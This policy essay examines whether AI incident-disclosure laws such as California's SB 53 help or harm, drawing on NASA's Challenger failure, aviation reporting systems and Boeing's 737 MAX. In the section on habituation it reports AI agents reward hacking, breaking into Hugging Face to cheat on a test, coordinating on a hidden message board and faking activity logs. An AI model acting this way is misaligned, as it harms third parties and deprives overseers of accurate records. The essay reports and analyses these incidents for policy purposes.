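Lawmakers have proposed the lower thresholds that critics predict, but none has appeared in the three state laws so far. Reason describes an early version of New York's bill that reached some models costing as little as $5 million to build, and a Michigan bill that would cover any company that spent $100 million in the past year and $5 million on a single model, regardless of computing power. New York dropped its lower figure, and Illinois also kept California's thresholds.

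CCIA objects that the California and New York bills focus on large developers and overlook small ones, whose models can be just as influential and risky. That may be true, but it is an argument for covering more small companies. Anyone who argues this can't consistently object that the law burdens start-ups, unless they actually want no law at all.

### Does OpenAI want a moat?

The charge of regulatory capture, meaning that an industry's leaders bend the rules to their own advantage, became more pointed in August 2026, when OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported that the company wanted stronger cybersecurity requirements as well as the monitoring duty. Darren Kimura, chief executive of AI Squared, said such rules could become a "moat" around established companies,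 because newer ones would need more safety staff, internal policies and monitoring technology. His warning is more credible because AI Squared specializes in AI control systems and would presumably gain customers from a monitoring mandate. Kimura also said the protections may be needed anyway.

OpenAI had already tightened its own security after its models broke into Hugging Face, and it reported "great cost and delays to frontier research" as a result. It would lose little if the law required the same safeguards, while a rival without them would have to catch up. This gives OpenAI a commercial motive to support such a law. But any company that adopts an expensive safeguard first has the same motive, even if it acted purely out of caution, so the motive doesn't show whether the rule is bad.

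A mandate favors large developers if its cost does not grow in proportion to their size. OpenAI said its safeguards took substantial engineering work and a meaningful amount of computing power. If monitoring used 2 percent of the computation in a training run, a company spending $140 million would pay $2.8 million and one spending $1.4 billion would pay $28 million, so the larger company would gain no advantage. Engineering costs do favor the larger company, because a small team has to build much the same system as a large one. A state could shrink that advantage by letting companies share tools or buy them from outside.

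The moat also needs someone to keep out. While the thresholds stay where they are, the companies that would bear the full cost are OpenAI's largest competitors. Kimura's argument is about what happens if the requirements eventually reach more companies, so it depends on the same creep as the small-firm objection. As for SB 53 itself, OpenAI lobbied against it and CCIA joined a coalition letter opposing it, which is hard to square with the idea that the industry's leaders designed the law to protect themselves. (Anthropic's early support for a transparency law fits the charge better.)

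Small companies might even benefit from reporting, because a young company has few other ways to prove that its record is clean. Sean McGregor, who launched the open-source AI Incident Database, told Bloomberg Government that without good public statistics, people will blame the most responsible companies for harm done by the least responsible one.

### Compelled speech

The First Amendment limits the government's power to make people speak as well as its power to silence them. Companies have used it to challenge several California disclosure laws, and how much the state must prove depends on the kind of speech. For most compelled speech, courts apply "strict scrutiny", which requires the law to serve a compelling interest and be narrowly tailored to it. Few laws survive this test. Commercial speech usually gets "intermediate scrutiny", which requires the law to directly advance a substantial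 interest without going further than necessary. The most lenient test, named after the 1985 case *Zauderer*, covers commercial disclosures that are purely factual and uncontroversial.

A 2022 California law required large social media companies to report twice a year on whether and how they defined categories such as hate speech and disinformation. The state called this a transparency measure. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court whose rulings bind California's federal courts, reviewed the law in *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024). Judge Milan Smith reasoned that a company defining hate speech is giving its opinion on a contested political subject. The court found that this part of the law would probably fail strict scrutiny because the state could have informed users with less intrusive disclosures. It did not decide whether the state may require plainer reports on the text of a company's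 terms of service and how the company enforces them.

In November 2026, a divided panel of the same court let California require large companies to report emissions from their own operations and from the energy they buy, according to WilmerHale's *Ninth Circuit Allows SB 253 Scope 1 and 2 Reporting to Proceed* (2026). The panel found that the state's climate disclosure laws were probably unconstitutional where they required reports on other supply-chain emissions and on climate-related financial risk. Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026) explains that the court objected to the risk reports because they required predictions about uncertain events and value judgments about how climate change should shape a company's strategy. The rulings are preliminary, and further review is likely.

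The only one of these cases to concern AI is xAI's suit against AB 2013, which requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) reproduces much of Judge Jesus Bernal's March order refusing to block the law. Bernal treated the summaries as commercial speech that helps customers choose between models, and applied intermediate scrutiny. But he also saw a "distinct possibility" that xAI would win in the end. The Ninth Circuit heard the appeal on November 18 and had not ruled by November 28, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*

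The last column of this table compares each duty with the most similar duty in SB 53. The comparisons are inferences from the judges' reasoning, not rulings.

| Duty | Test applied | Result so far | Nearest relative in SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Define hate speech and similar categories | Strict | Probably unconstitutional | None close |
| Report a company's own emissions | Intermediate | In force | Incident reports |
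| Report climate-related financial risk | Strict | Probably unconstitutional | Safety frameworks and risk assessments |
| Summarize training data | Intermediate | In force, appeal pending | Basic facts in transparency reports |

An incident report states what happened in a company's own operations, so it looks fairly safe. A summary of catastrophic risk is more exposed because it involves predictions about a politicized subject. California could answer that the disclosures SB 53 requires concern hazards of developers' own products, which makes them closer to product warnings than to essays on climate policy. Whistleblower protection doesn't require the company to say anything.

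Evidence that a mandate works will also matter in court. In upholding the rule on companies' own emissions, the Ninth Circuit credited studies that found emissions reductions of about 7 to 8 percent under mandatory reporting. It rejected the supply-chain rule partly because the state had no such evidence. Under intermediate scrutiny, a disclosure duty that has no effect is harder to defend legally as well as on policy grounds.

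The small-firm objection applies much more strongly to AB 2013 than to SB 53, because AB 2013 has no size threshold. But xAI is not a small firm, and supporters of the law, including the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project (2026), argue that the company has already complied without apparent harm to its business.

The larger danger is that xAI wins on broad grounds. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports that lawyers fear such a ruling could undermine SB 53 and its counterparts in New York and Illinois. Ben Rashkovich, a lawyer for a group supporting California, expects the state to prevail, and Chris MacKenzie of Americans for Responsible Innovation puts xAI's chances at "probably pretty low". Still, if xAI did win, repealing the mandate would not undo the constitutional precedent. A broadly drafted disclosure law can therefore fail the cheap-and-reversible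 test even if compliance costs almost nothing, and the precedent may undermine narrower laws that would have survived on their own.

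## The objection that reporting replaces binding rules and makes failures routine

People who want stricter law have the opposite complaint, that disclosure duties require too little of developers. If a company finds that a model it has already released poses a substantial catastrophic risk, SB 53 itself doesn't require the company to reduce that risk, as Americans for Responsible Innovation pointed out in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025). The company must follow its own framework, but it can drop a promise by publishing a new version of the framework.

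That makes SB 53 weak, but a weak law can still be better than none. To show that people will regret it, critics have to show that it does harm. Some make the displacement argument, that legislators who have passed a disclosure law feel they have dealt with the problem and so never pass a stronger one. Others worry about habituation, in which companies and officials read so many reports of failures that end harmlessly that they come to treat the failures as normal.

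### What the 2024 veto cost

In August 2024, eight of California's members of Congress wrote to Governor Newsom that the concerns behind SB 1047 were "hypothetical". He vetoed the bill the next month. In his veto message, he made his own displacement argument, that a law covering only the largest models could give the public a "false sense of security". The bill's author, state senator Scott Wiener, then wrote SB 53, which left out SB 1047's outside audits and shutdown requirement.

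After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, asked people on both sides whether the veto of SB 1047 had been a mistake. Wiener said he believed the bill would have covered the incident. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the policy group Encode AI, said that by then the state could have been setting up mandatory audits and requiring companies to guard against loss of control. An unnamed former OpenAI employee said the veto had set state policy back roughly two years. Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna, two of the members of Congress who had opposed the bill, had no regrets, and Khanna said that regulation should be federal.

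The two-year estimate is about right for audits. SB 1047 would have required them from January 2026, and Illinois will require them from 2028. It is much less clear that an audit would have prevented the break-in, because the first audit might not have been finished by July and would mainly have checked whether OpenAI was following its own safety plan.

But an auditor with legal powers could have learned more afterwards. Outside researchers from the nonprofits METR and Redwood Research investigated the incident on OpenAI's terms. They examined 18 days of activity, although the company had noticed irregularities as early as May. They also agreed not to assess OpenAI's safeguards or how well it had responded.

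These harms come from the veto, however, which Newsom issued a year before he signed SB 53, so the disclosure law can't have displaced the vetoed bill. Perhaps the prospect of a milder bill made the veto easier, but nobody can measure that. The best evidence of displacement is a spokesperson's reply when Mission Local asked the governor's office about the veto. The spokesperson said the question ignored SB 53, which is how an official would answer if passing one law had become a reason not to discuss another. But Newsom had also said that SB 53 "does a little, not enough", so he wasn't satisfied with it.

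### Whether SB 53 led to anything stronger

Supporters of disclosure reply that it helps bring about stricter rules. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues describe SB 53 as a way to generate evidence for later policy. If they are right, we would expect California to have adopted stricter rules once the evidence of danger grew, rather than stopping at disclosure as the displacement argument implies.

California went further than SB 53 in September 2026, when Newsom signed a law that creates a system for certifying independent organizations to review AI models and sets independence standards for AI auditors, according to his *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026). The order, issued on September 18, told state agencies to draft new safety rules. Kuang (2026) reported in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* that it revived the "kill switch" from the bill Newsom had vetoed. In November his office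 announced next steps on mandatory safety standards (*Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). Within 14 months of SB 53's signing, the state was working on both of the main requirements that Wiener had given up.

This counts against displacement, but it supports the supporters' reply less than it seems to. The order mentions AI agents that defeated their developers' security protocols and people who apparently tried to make bioweapons with AI. The public learned of the best-known case from Hugging Face and OpenAI, and a state official testified that it fell below SB 53's reporting threshold. Stronger measures followed an incident, and probably would have without SB 53. The law may have helped less directly, by making a state office responsible for AI incidents and giving legislators a statute to amend.

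The new measures are also unfinished. Certifying auditors doesn't require companies to hire them, and a new governor could withdraw the order after Newsom leaves office in January 2027. The legislators who wrote the three state laws don't seem to think legislation will move fast enough. KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026) reports that in early September Wiener, Alex Bores of New York and Daniel Didech of Illinois asked the leading developers to negotiate a pact on the pace of development, with independent verification. They said the pact would not replace government action, but that AI was likely to advance faster than governments could act.

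### Federal bills that would set a ceiling

California's legislature passes hundreds of bills a year and can easily return to a subject. Americans for Responsible Innovation notes that Congress may take years to update a law even when most members agree that it should. A weak federal law would therefore probably outlast a weak state one. The federal law would do the most damage if it also barred states from going further, which is called preemption.

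In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to drop a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. The moratorium offered nothing in return, but the 2026 proposals would preempt state laws in exchange for federal duties. The Obernolte–Trahan draft, the Great American AI Act, would suspend for three years state laws that "specifically" regulate the development of AI models.

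Charlie Bullock of LawAI considers the draft the best federal framework for frontier AI so far, but thinks it would do more harm than good as written. In *Congress Should Do Something* (2026), he would accept a trade in which federal audits, transparency and incident reporting replaced the three states' versions. His main worry is the laws states haven't passed yet. He expects the risks to become harder to deny, and states to pass laws between 2027 and 2029 that were politically unrealistic in 2026. Preemption would block those laws too, and might lock in a framework that was good for 2026 but inadequate later.

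On July 23 the two representatives introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, with four cosponsors, two from each party, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Trahan's office says the bill would bar states from imposing new duties on AI developers concerning transparency, audits or incident reporting for catastrophic risk. The summary names the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets and mentions no expiry date.

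In return, the bill goes well beyond disclosure. The largest developers would have to let a licensed outside organization continuously assess whether their precautions were adequate. If a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend it for 45 days on a preliminary finding and for a renewable 90 days on a full finding. Someone who wants binding rules might reasonably accept that trade.

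But the ceiling is lower than it first appears. The summary says that a federal official could raise the thresholds of computing power, revenue and spending that bring a company under the law, and mentions no power to lower them. If better algorithms let smaller developers build equally dangerous models, the states would be barred from covering them and the official would be unable to, so Congress would have to pass another law.

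Timing is another problem. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026), a review of OpenAI's June proposal, warns that Congress could override the state laws long before the federal replacement works, because the replacement depends on tests and assessors that don't exist yet. Khan notes that four years after Congress passed a law on reporting cyberattacks against critical infrastructure, the definition of a reportable incident still wasn't settled.

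Whether the trade is a good one depends heavily on how long preemption lasts. Suppose a federal law would add 5 units of safety a year to what the states already provide. Without it, states have a 25 percent chance each year of passing a stronger law, which would be worth 10 units a year from then on.

| Length of preemption | Gain from the federal law | Expected loss of stronger state laws |
|---|---|---|
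| 3 years | 15 | 12.7 |
| 5 years | 25 | 27.1 |
| 10 years | 50 | 71.7 |

The trade is worth making if the ban on stronger laws lasts three years, but not if it lasts five. Such laws take time to pass, so most of what the ban gives up comes in its later years. The exact length at which the trade stops being worthwhile depends on invented numbers, and someone who expects very dangerous models by 2028 would give the first three years much more weight.

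None of these proposals has become law. Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). In Congress, displacement is therefore still a forecast. The objection also applies more to preemption clauses than to disclosure, since a federal reporting law that let states add their own requirements would create no legal ceiling.

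### How NASA came to accept damaged seals

The argument that reporting makes failures routine would apply even to a perfectly drafted reporting law. The classic example is the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart 73 seconds after launch on January 28, 1986, killing all seven people aboard. Two rubber O-rings were supposed to seal a joint in one of the booster rockets, but hot gas had leaked through it.

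Early accounts blamed managers who had broken safety rules to keep to a schedule. The sociologist Diane Vaughan, in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), concluded that managers and engineers at NASA and its contractor, Morton Thiokol, had mostly followed the rules. They reported problems with the seals, reviewed them and formally accepted them, over and over. Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance, and it happened roughly as follows:

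1. The designers expected no hot gas to damage the O-rings. After the second shuttle flight, in 1981, engineers found that gas had eroded one of them by about a twentieth of an inch.
2. The engineers investigated. Tests showed that a ring with deeper damage would still seal, and there was a second ring behind it. They classified the erosion as an acceptable risk.
3. Erosion appeared on more flights in 1984. Because it was within the limit from the tests, engineers took it as confirmation that they understood the problem.
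4. In January 1985, on the coldest launch so far, gas blew past a first ring. That April it burned right through one and damaged the backup, on which the case for safety depended. NASA placed a formal constraint on further launches, then waived it before each one.
5. On the night before Challenger's last flight, Thiokol's engineers advised against launching below 53°F, the seal temperature on the previous coldest launch. NASA managers challenged their evidence, and Thiokol's managers overruled them.

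Each decision looked reasonable compared with the one before it. Nobody ever chose the overall change, but the standard had moved from no damage, to damage within a limit, to damage that the backup would contain.

The engineers' evidence on the night before the Challenger launch was weak partly because they looked only at flights with seal damage, which had occurred in both warm and cool weather. The presidential commission that investigated the accident added the flights without damage and found that seals had been damaged on all four flights at 63°F or below, but on only three of the 20 at 66°F or above. Incident reporting laws also collect failures and leave out uneventful cases, so people reading the reports could miss a pattern in the same way.

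Harmless anomalies are reassuring, and up to a point they should be. Suppose engineers think it equally likely that a backup is sturdy, so that 1 anomaly in 1,000 ends in disaster, or fragile, so that 1 in 20 does. After ten harmless anomalies, the probability that the backup is fragile is

0.95¹⁰ / (0.95¹⁰ + 0.999¹⁰) ≈ 0.38.

That is a modest fall from 0.5. The chance that the next anomaly ends in disaster drops from about 2.6 percent to 1.9 percent. If anomalies have meanwhile become twice as common, the total risk has risen. A team that treats ten lucky escapes as proof of safety overestimates the strength of the evidence, and more reports of the same kind will make it more confident.

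People do seem to make this mistake. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008), Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley found that participants who knew about earlier near misses were more willing to take a risk with a simulated Mars rover than participants who didn't.

### When disclosure makes advice worse

Disclosure can also change how the person disclosing behaves. Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore tested this in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005). They showed some students a jar of coins, briefly and from a distance, and paid them to guess its value accurately. Other students, the advisers, could examine the jar closely and suggest a value. The researchers paid some advisers when the guess was accurate and others when it was high. In one version, the guessers knew that their adviser gained from a high guess.

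| Adviser's incentive | Average advice | Average guess |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate guess | $16.48 | $14.21 |
| High guess, not disclosed | $20.16 | $16.81 |
| High guess, disclosed | $24.16 | $18.14 |

Disclosing the conflict of interest raised the average advice by $4.00. The guessers became more suspicious, and the gap between advice and guess grew from $3.35 to $6.02. But this extra discount of $2.67 was too small to cancel the extra exaggeration. The guessers became less accurate and earned less, while the advisers earned more.

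Cain and his colleagues suggested two reasons. An adviser who expects the listener to discount the advice may exaggerate to compensate. Disclosure may also act as a moral license, making the adviser feel freer to mislead someone who has been warned. By analogy, a developer that has published a frank account of a model's faults might feel freer to release the model.

The experiment is a better analogy for safety frameworks and risk assessments than for incident reports. Like the advice, a framework or assessment is an interested party's judgment that outsiders find hard to check, whereas an incident report mostly states facts. The advisers also faced no penalty for exaggerating, while SB 53 forbids materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Nor could the advisers avoid their conflict of interest. When Sunita Sah and Loewenstein let advisers choose whether to have one, in *Nothing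 to Declare* (2014), disclosure led more of them to avoid it. Developers can't stop wanting revenue, but they can often fix a fault before they have to report it, so a reporting duty might lead them to fix more faults.

### Habituation or learning after the 2026 disclosures

Cheating by AI models, which developers call "reward hacking," is the closest parallel to O-ring erosion. A model reward hacks when it gets a high score without doing the task properly, for instance by writing code that works only on the test cases. In February 2025, Anthropic's system card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet described this behavior as occasional. Three months later, the card for Claude 4 included a section on it with measurements, and developers' reports have since come to include such findings routinely.

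That could be step two of Vaughan's sequence, in which engineers name and measure a fault and the launches continue. But the Claude 4 card also reported that the new models hard-coded answers about two-thirds less often than their predecessor, whereas NASA's engineers measured erosion without reducing it.

The Hugging Face break-in makes the pessimistic reading more plausible. OpenAI's agents attacked another company to cheat on a cybersecurity test, a far more serious form of a familiar fault. About 1,200 agents found a hidden message board, around 700 joined the attack, and some faked parts of their activity logs. Calvin says that OpenAI seems to have continued "business as usual" after the early red flags. That would resemble NASA's waivers, but nobody outside OpenAI has established it, because the outside investigators had agreed not to examine the company's response.

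The public reaction showed no sign of habituation. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation, and in November the state sued OpenAI, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times. Members of Congress demanded records from the company, mostly without success. Representative Greg Casar called for mandatory testing and disclosure of security incidents (Kahn and Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot*). Anthropic and Meta later disclosed incidents of their own.

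On July 28, a week after OpenAI's disclosure, more than 1,100 AI company employees asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of pacing automated AI research. The organizers may well have started before the disclosure, so it was probably only part of the reason for the request.

Earlier scares seem to have made people more alert to this one, whereas at NASA each anomaly made the next one easier to accept. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge told Kahn and Forlini that the break-in alone might not have led to regulation, but that the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model had already alarmed American officials in April.

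Still, a strong reaction to the first dramatic case is weak evidence against habituation, which takes repetition. NASA investigated its first eroded O-ring seriously as well. The test will be how companies and officials respond to the tenth such incident, and there are several things they could check in the meantime:

| | Habituation | Learning |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's stated limits | It loosens them after a breach | It keeps or tightens them |
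| Similar failures per million hours of use | Steady or rising | Falling |
| Effect on the next release | The developer grants an exception | It delays or redesigns |
| Who declares the problem solved | The team that wants to release | Someone with nothing to gain from release |

OpenAI's tighter security, which it said delayed its research at great cost, fits the right-hand column. The later disclosures from several companies fit either column, because the companies may be having more failures or just disclosing more of them.

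SB 53 helps with the first row because it requires large developers to publish and justify material changes to their frameworks. It is much less useful for the second row because companies don't have to report how heavily they use their models. If California's first yearly summary, due in 2027, lists twice as many incidents as the next one, readers won't know whether the models became safer or the companies ran them less.

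## What aviation's reporting systems achieved and missed

Aviation regulators count flights as well as incidents, so they can calculate failure rates, which California's yearly summary will leave out. They have also collected confidential reports for fifty years, so people designing AI incident reporting often start with aviation.

### How a pilot's report travels

In December 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountain while approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, killing all 92 people aboard. The pilots and air traffic control had misunderstood each other. According to NASA (2021), a United Airlines crew had misunderstood an instruction in the same way six weeks earlier and narrowly missed the same mountain. The United pilots told their company, but it had no channel for warning other airlines.

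The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, started a reporting program the following May. But the FAA also fines pilots and suspends their licenses, so it was asking them to confess to the agency that could punish them. In April 1976 NASA, which has no such powers, began running the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) with FAA money. NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* describes the process:

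1. A pilot, controller, mechanic or other aviation worker sends NASA a report, online or by post. It can describe an unsafe event or just a hazard, such as a confusing chart.
2. Two analysts with aviation experience read it within five working days. If it describes a hazard that someone should fix, NASA can send out an alert.
3. The analysts combine reports of the same event and choose some for full analysis. They may phone the reporter with questions.
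4. NASA removes the strip of the form that carries the reporter's name and address, and returns it as proof of filing. It also deletes other identifying details.
5. The anonymous record goes into a public database, and NASA destroys the original.

In exchange, the reporter gets limited immunity. The FAA may still find that a pilot broke a rule, but it won't impose a fine or suspension if the violation was inadvertent, the pilot filed within ten days, and the FAA hasn't found another violation by that pilot in the previous five years. The immunity doesn't cover crimes, accidents or cases that reveal a lack of competence. A separate regulation stops the FAA from using ASRS reports in enforcement.

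The immunity applies even if the FAA learns of the violation from another source. If radar shows that a pilot flew at the wrong altitude, the returned strip still protects that pilot. So people who suspect somebody noticed their mistake have a strong reason to file, which probably explains much of the system's volume.

NASA received 106,087 aviation safety reports in 2023, or about 408 every working day. Officials expected to issue about 243 alerts that year, roughly one for every 440 reports (General Aviation News, *More than 100,000 NASA reports expected to be filed in 2023*, 2023). NASA sends "alert bulletins" for urgent hazards and "for your information" notices for lesser ones, and discusses some of them with the FAA in a monthly call. It also publishes lessons in a newsletter. NASA can't order anyone to fix a hazard, but after one 2023 notice about confusing taxiway markings, the Los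 Angeles airport agreed to repaint a faded "X", make it larger and move it.

Skilled people have to read the reports, and their number doesn't automatically grow as more reports come in. A former ASRS director told InvestigateWest that the system's funding had been flat since 1997 while reports reached record levels, and that about ten part-time experts reviewed them all.

### Investigators, airlines and the European rule

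ASRS excludes accidents because the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) handles them. The NTSB has to investigate every civil aviation accident in the United States, whether or not anyone involved wants to talk. It is independent of the FAA and can recommend changes but not impose them.

Airlines run their own voluntary programs. A committee from the airline, the pilots' union and the FAA reviews each report, and the airline can't use an accepted report to discipline a pilot. The committee rejects reports that involve gross negligence, substance abuse or deliberate falsification. Controllers have a similar program, but they must also report certain events, such as aircraft getting too close together. Many airlines also analyze flight-recorder data, which doesn't require anyone to file a report.

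In *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, Wei and Heim (2025) suggest that one industry needs separate reporting channels for learning and accountability, because few systems manage both. A system meant for learning has to reassure the people who report, while one meant for accountability has to be able to punish them.

The European Union requires aviation staff to report incidents but also tries to reassure them. Under Regulation 376/2014, pilots, controllers, engineers and others must report certain listed occurrences within 72 hours. Their employer then has another 72 hours to notify the authorities. If the employer's analysis finds a safety risk, the employer must normally send the authorities preliminary results within 30 days and final ones within three months. SB 53 has comparable deadlines for the first report but doesn't require the analysis.

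The regulation protects reporters through a principle called "just culture". Employers and authorities shouldn't punish front-line staff for actions or decisions in keeping with their training and experience, but they shouldn't tolerate gross negligence, willful violations or destructive acts. Unlike a blame-free system, just culture requires somebody to decide which mistakes were reasonable.

### Whether reporting made flying safer

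Flying became safer while these systems grew. *Airline safety: Still getting better?* (Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra, 2024) estimated that a passenger's risk of dying fell 39-fold worldwide, from 1 in 350,000 boardings in 1968–1977 to 1 in 13.7 million in 2018–2022.

Aviation also changed in many other ways. Around the time of the TWA crash, the FAA required airliners to carry a device that warns pilots when they are about to fly into the ground. Engines became more reliable, airlines trained crews in realistic simulators, and airliners got equipment that warns of other aircraft. By its 40th anniversary, ASRS was one of 185 sources that the FAA and the industry used to monitor risk, according to NASA.

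The contribution of one source is hard to isolate statistically. Suppose reporting cut fatal accidents by 10 percent, and we compare two periods of equal length, one without reporting and one with it. If the period without reporting has λ fatal accidents on average, the expected difference is 0.1λ, with a standard error of about √(1.9λ). For the expected difference to be twice the standard error, λ must be about 760. American airlines have had far fewer fatal accidents than that since ASRS began.

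The number of reports doesn't measure safety either. ASRS received about 400 reports a month in its early days and 8,841 a month in 2023, even though flying became safer over that period.

The better evidence is individual repairs traceable to a report, like the taxiway marking in Los Angeles. NASA had issued more than 8,150 alerts, according to a recent issue of its newsletter, *CALLBACK*. Some of them very likely prevented accidents, but nobody can say how many. The system costs so little compared with a crash that it would only have to prevent a few crashes to be worthwhile.

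### Fifteen thousand close encounters near Washington

On January 29, 2025, an Army Black Hawk helicopter and a regional jet collided near Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport, killing all 67 people aboard both aircraft. The helicopter was following a charted route along the Potomac River that passed under the approach to one of the runways. NTSB (2025) calculated that a helicopter flying at the route's maximum altitude of 200 feet might have only about 75 feet of vertical separation from a landing airplane.

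Controllers relied on "visual separation", in which a helicopter crew says it can see an airplane and takes responsibility for avoiding it. That night the crew twice said it had the jet in sight.

Other aircraft had come close to each other there before. The table uses counts from the NTSB's *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026), all of which concern helicopters and airplanes near the airport.

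| Source | Period | Close encounters | Per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radar: under 1 nautical mile apart horizontally and 400 feet vertically | Oct 2021–Dec 2024 | 15,214 | 4,681 |
| Radar: under 1,500 feet apart horizontally and 200 feet vertically | Oct 2021–Dec 2024 | 85 | 26 |
| Airline pilots' voluntary reports | Feb 2020–Oct 2024 | 85 | 18 |
| Controllers' mandatory reports | Mar 2013–Mar 2024 | 90 | 8 |
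| Controllers' voluntary reports | Jan 2011–Aug 2023 | 26 | 2 |
| ASRS | 1988–2024 | 33 | 0.9 |
| Army near-miss reports | Oct 2019–Feb 2025 | 0 | 0 |

The largest figure covers 1.6 percent of the airport's commercial flights in that period, and many of those crews were probably keeping a legal distance by eye. The 85 closest encounters are more worrying. They occurred about 26 times a year, and airline pilots filed reports at a broadly similar rate of 18 a year, although the two sets may not describe the same events. The voluntary system therefore collected a good deal of evidence, and the FAA and the airlines failed mainly in what they did with it.

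FAA software flagged 874 risky encounters around the airport between June 2022 and May 2025, and reviewers classified none of them as a near midair collision. Homendy (2026) told Congress in *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision* that the reviewers focused largely on whether anyone had broken a rule. The rules allowed visual separation, so an encounter could be dangerous even if everyone had followed them. The reviewers also didn't normally look up voluntary reports.

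The jet's operator, PSA Airlines, had no access to the radar counts. It required its pilots to report any cockpit alarm that told them to climb or descend to avoid another aircraft, but the alarm does not sound when a descending aircraft is below 900 feet, and the collision happened at about 278 feet. Reagan National looked safer than average by this measure, with 13.9 such alarms per 10,000 flights compared with 21.7 nationally.

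Some of the airport's controllers had identified the danger anyway. After a near miss in almost the same place in 2013, they formed a working group and proposed moving or closing that part of the helicopter route. Members recalled getting no explanation of why the FAA didn't adopt the idea. The group also asked to mark collision "hotspots" on the helicopter chart, but the FAA refused because its charting rules reserved that term for hazards on the ground.

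Protection from punishment didn't guarantee reports. Army pilots said they felt comfortable raising safety concerns, yet those in the brigade filed no hazard reports in the year before the collision. They may not have known how close they were coming to airliners, since a helicopter could set off an alarm in an airliner without the helicopter's crew finding out. One helicopter operator changed its procedures after learning of such alarms. The FAA's written protections were good, but some staff feared retaliation. A former quality-control specialist at the tower said managers discouraged reports because they made the facility "look bad".

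In *Midair Collision PSA Airlines Bombardier CRJ700 Airplane and Sikorsky UH-60 Military Helicopter*, the NTSB adopted 74 findings and 50 recommendations. Its probable cause begins with the FAA's decision to put a helicopter route close to a runway approach, followed by the FAA's failure to review its routes and data regularly or act on recommendations, and the overuse of visual separation. The Board also blamed the helicopter crew's failure to keep clear of the airplane, the workload in the tower, and the Army's failure to warn pilots about altimeter error. It listed poor data sharing as a contributing factor.

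Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy said, "The data was there," in WTOP's *NTSB makes urgent recommendation to partially shut down helicopter route* (2025). The FAA took that stretch of the route off its charts on March 14, 2025, about six weeks after the collision, though it could presumably have done so in 2013.

This is partly the habituation that critics of reporting fear. Homendy cites Vaughan's normalization of deviance to explain how some pilots came to say they had traffic in sight before they had found it. But she proposes more disclosure as the remedy. The NTSB wants the FAA to define close encounters objectively, publish a database of them, and promptly tell everyone involved. An outsider with those figures could have asked why the route was still open.

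### What Boeing knew about the 737 MAX

Pilots and controllers at Reagan National could at least see the hazard, but pilots of the Boeing 737 MAX experienced the symptoms of a fault without knowing its cause. A new system, MCAS, could automatically push the plane's nose down based on a single sensor's reading, and Boeing had not described it in the pilots' manuals.

In October 2018 a faulty sensor triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight from Bali to Jakarta. The crew regained control by switching off the motor that MCAS was using, then landed safely. The captain logged several faults but didn't mention that step. Mechanics worked on the faults he had listed, and the airplane crashed on its next flight, killing 189 people. As with TWA 514, an earlier crew had survived the same problem. This time the earlier crew did file a report, but they couldn't name MCAS because they didn't know it existed.

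Boeing knew much more than it told the FAA. *The Design, Development and Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the majority staff of the House transportation committee, describes a 2012 simulator test in which a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted MCAS activation and judged the result catastrophic. Boeing didn't share that finding with the FAA. In 2017, its engineers discovered that the warning meant to show when the two sensors disagreed didn't work on most of the airplanes, but the company told neither the FAA nor the airlines until after the Lion Air crash. In a 2021 settlement with the Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS.

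American pilots sent ASRS complaints about the MAX, including some about its inadequate manual, but these came after the first crash. More pilot reports would not have uncovered the simulator test. Uncovering it would have required an honest disclosure from Boeing, an employee willing to speak up, or an outside tester with access to the design.

SB 53 puts its main duties on the company that builds the model, whose position is like Boeing's. Boeing had legal duties to the regulator that certified its airplane but still withheld important information from it. A reporting law for AI developers has the same weakness unless someone else can check what they report.

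Even an accurate warning may not prevent another crash. After the Lion Air crash, an FAA analysis estimated that the MAX could have about 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime without a fix. The FAA let it keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. In March 2019 a second MAX crashed in Ethiopia, killing 157 people.

### Where the analogy with AI is weak

Most ASRS reports come from individuals describing events they took part in or saw. According to NASA (2021), airline flight crews filed 52.9 percent of reports, private and other general-aviation pilots 21.4 percent, and controllers 4.4 percent. Pilots usually worry most about a fine or a suspended license, which the FAA can waive without giving up much. They also share the danger with their passengers. Under SB 53, incident reports come from companies, whose worries include lawsuits, lost customers and new regulation. A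 safe harbor covering all of those would require the public to give up much more.

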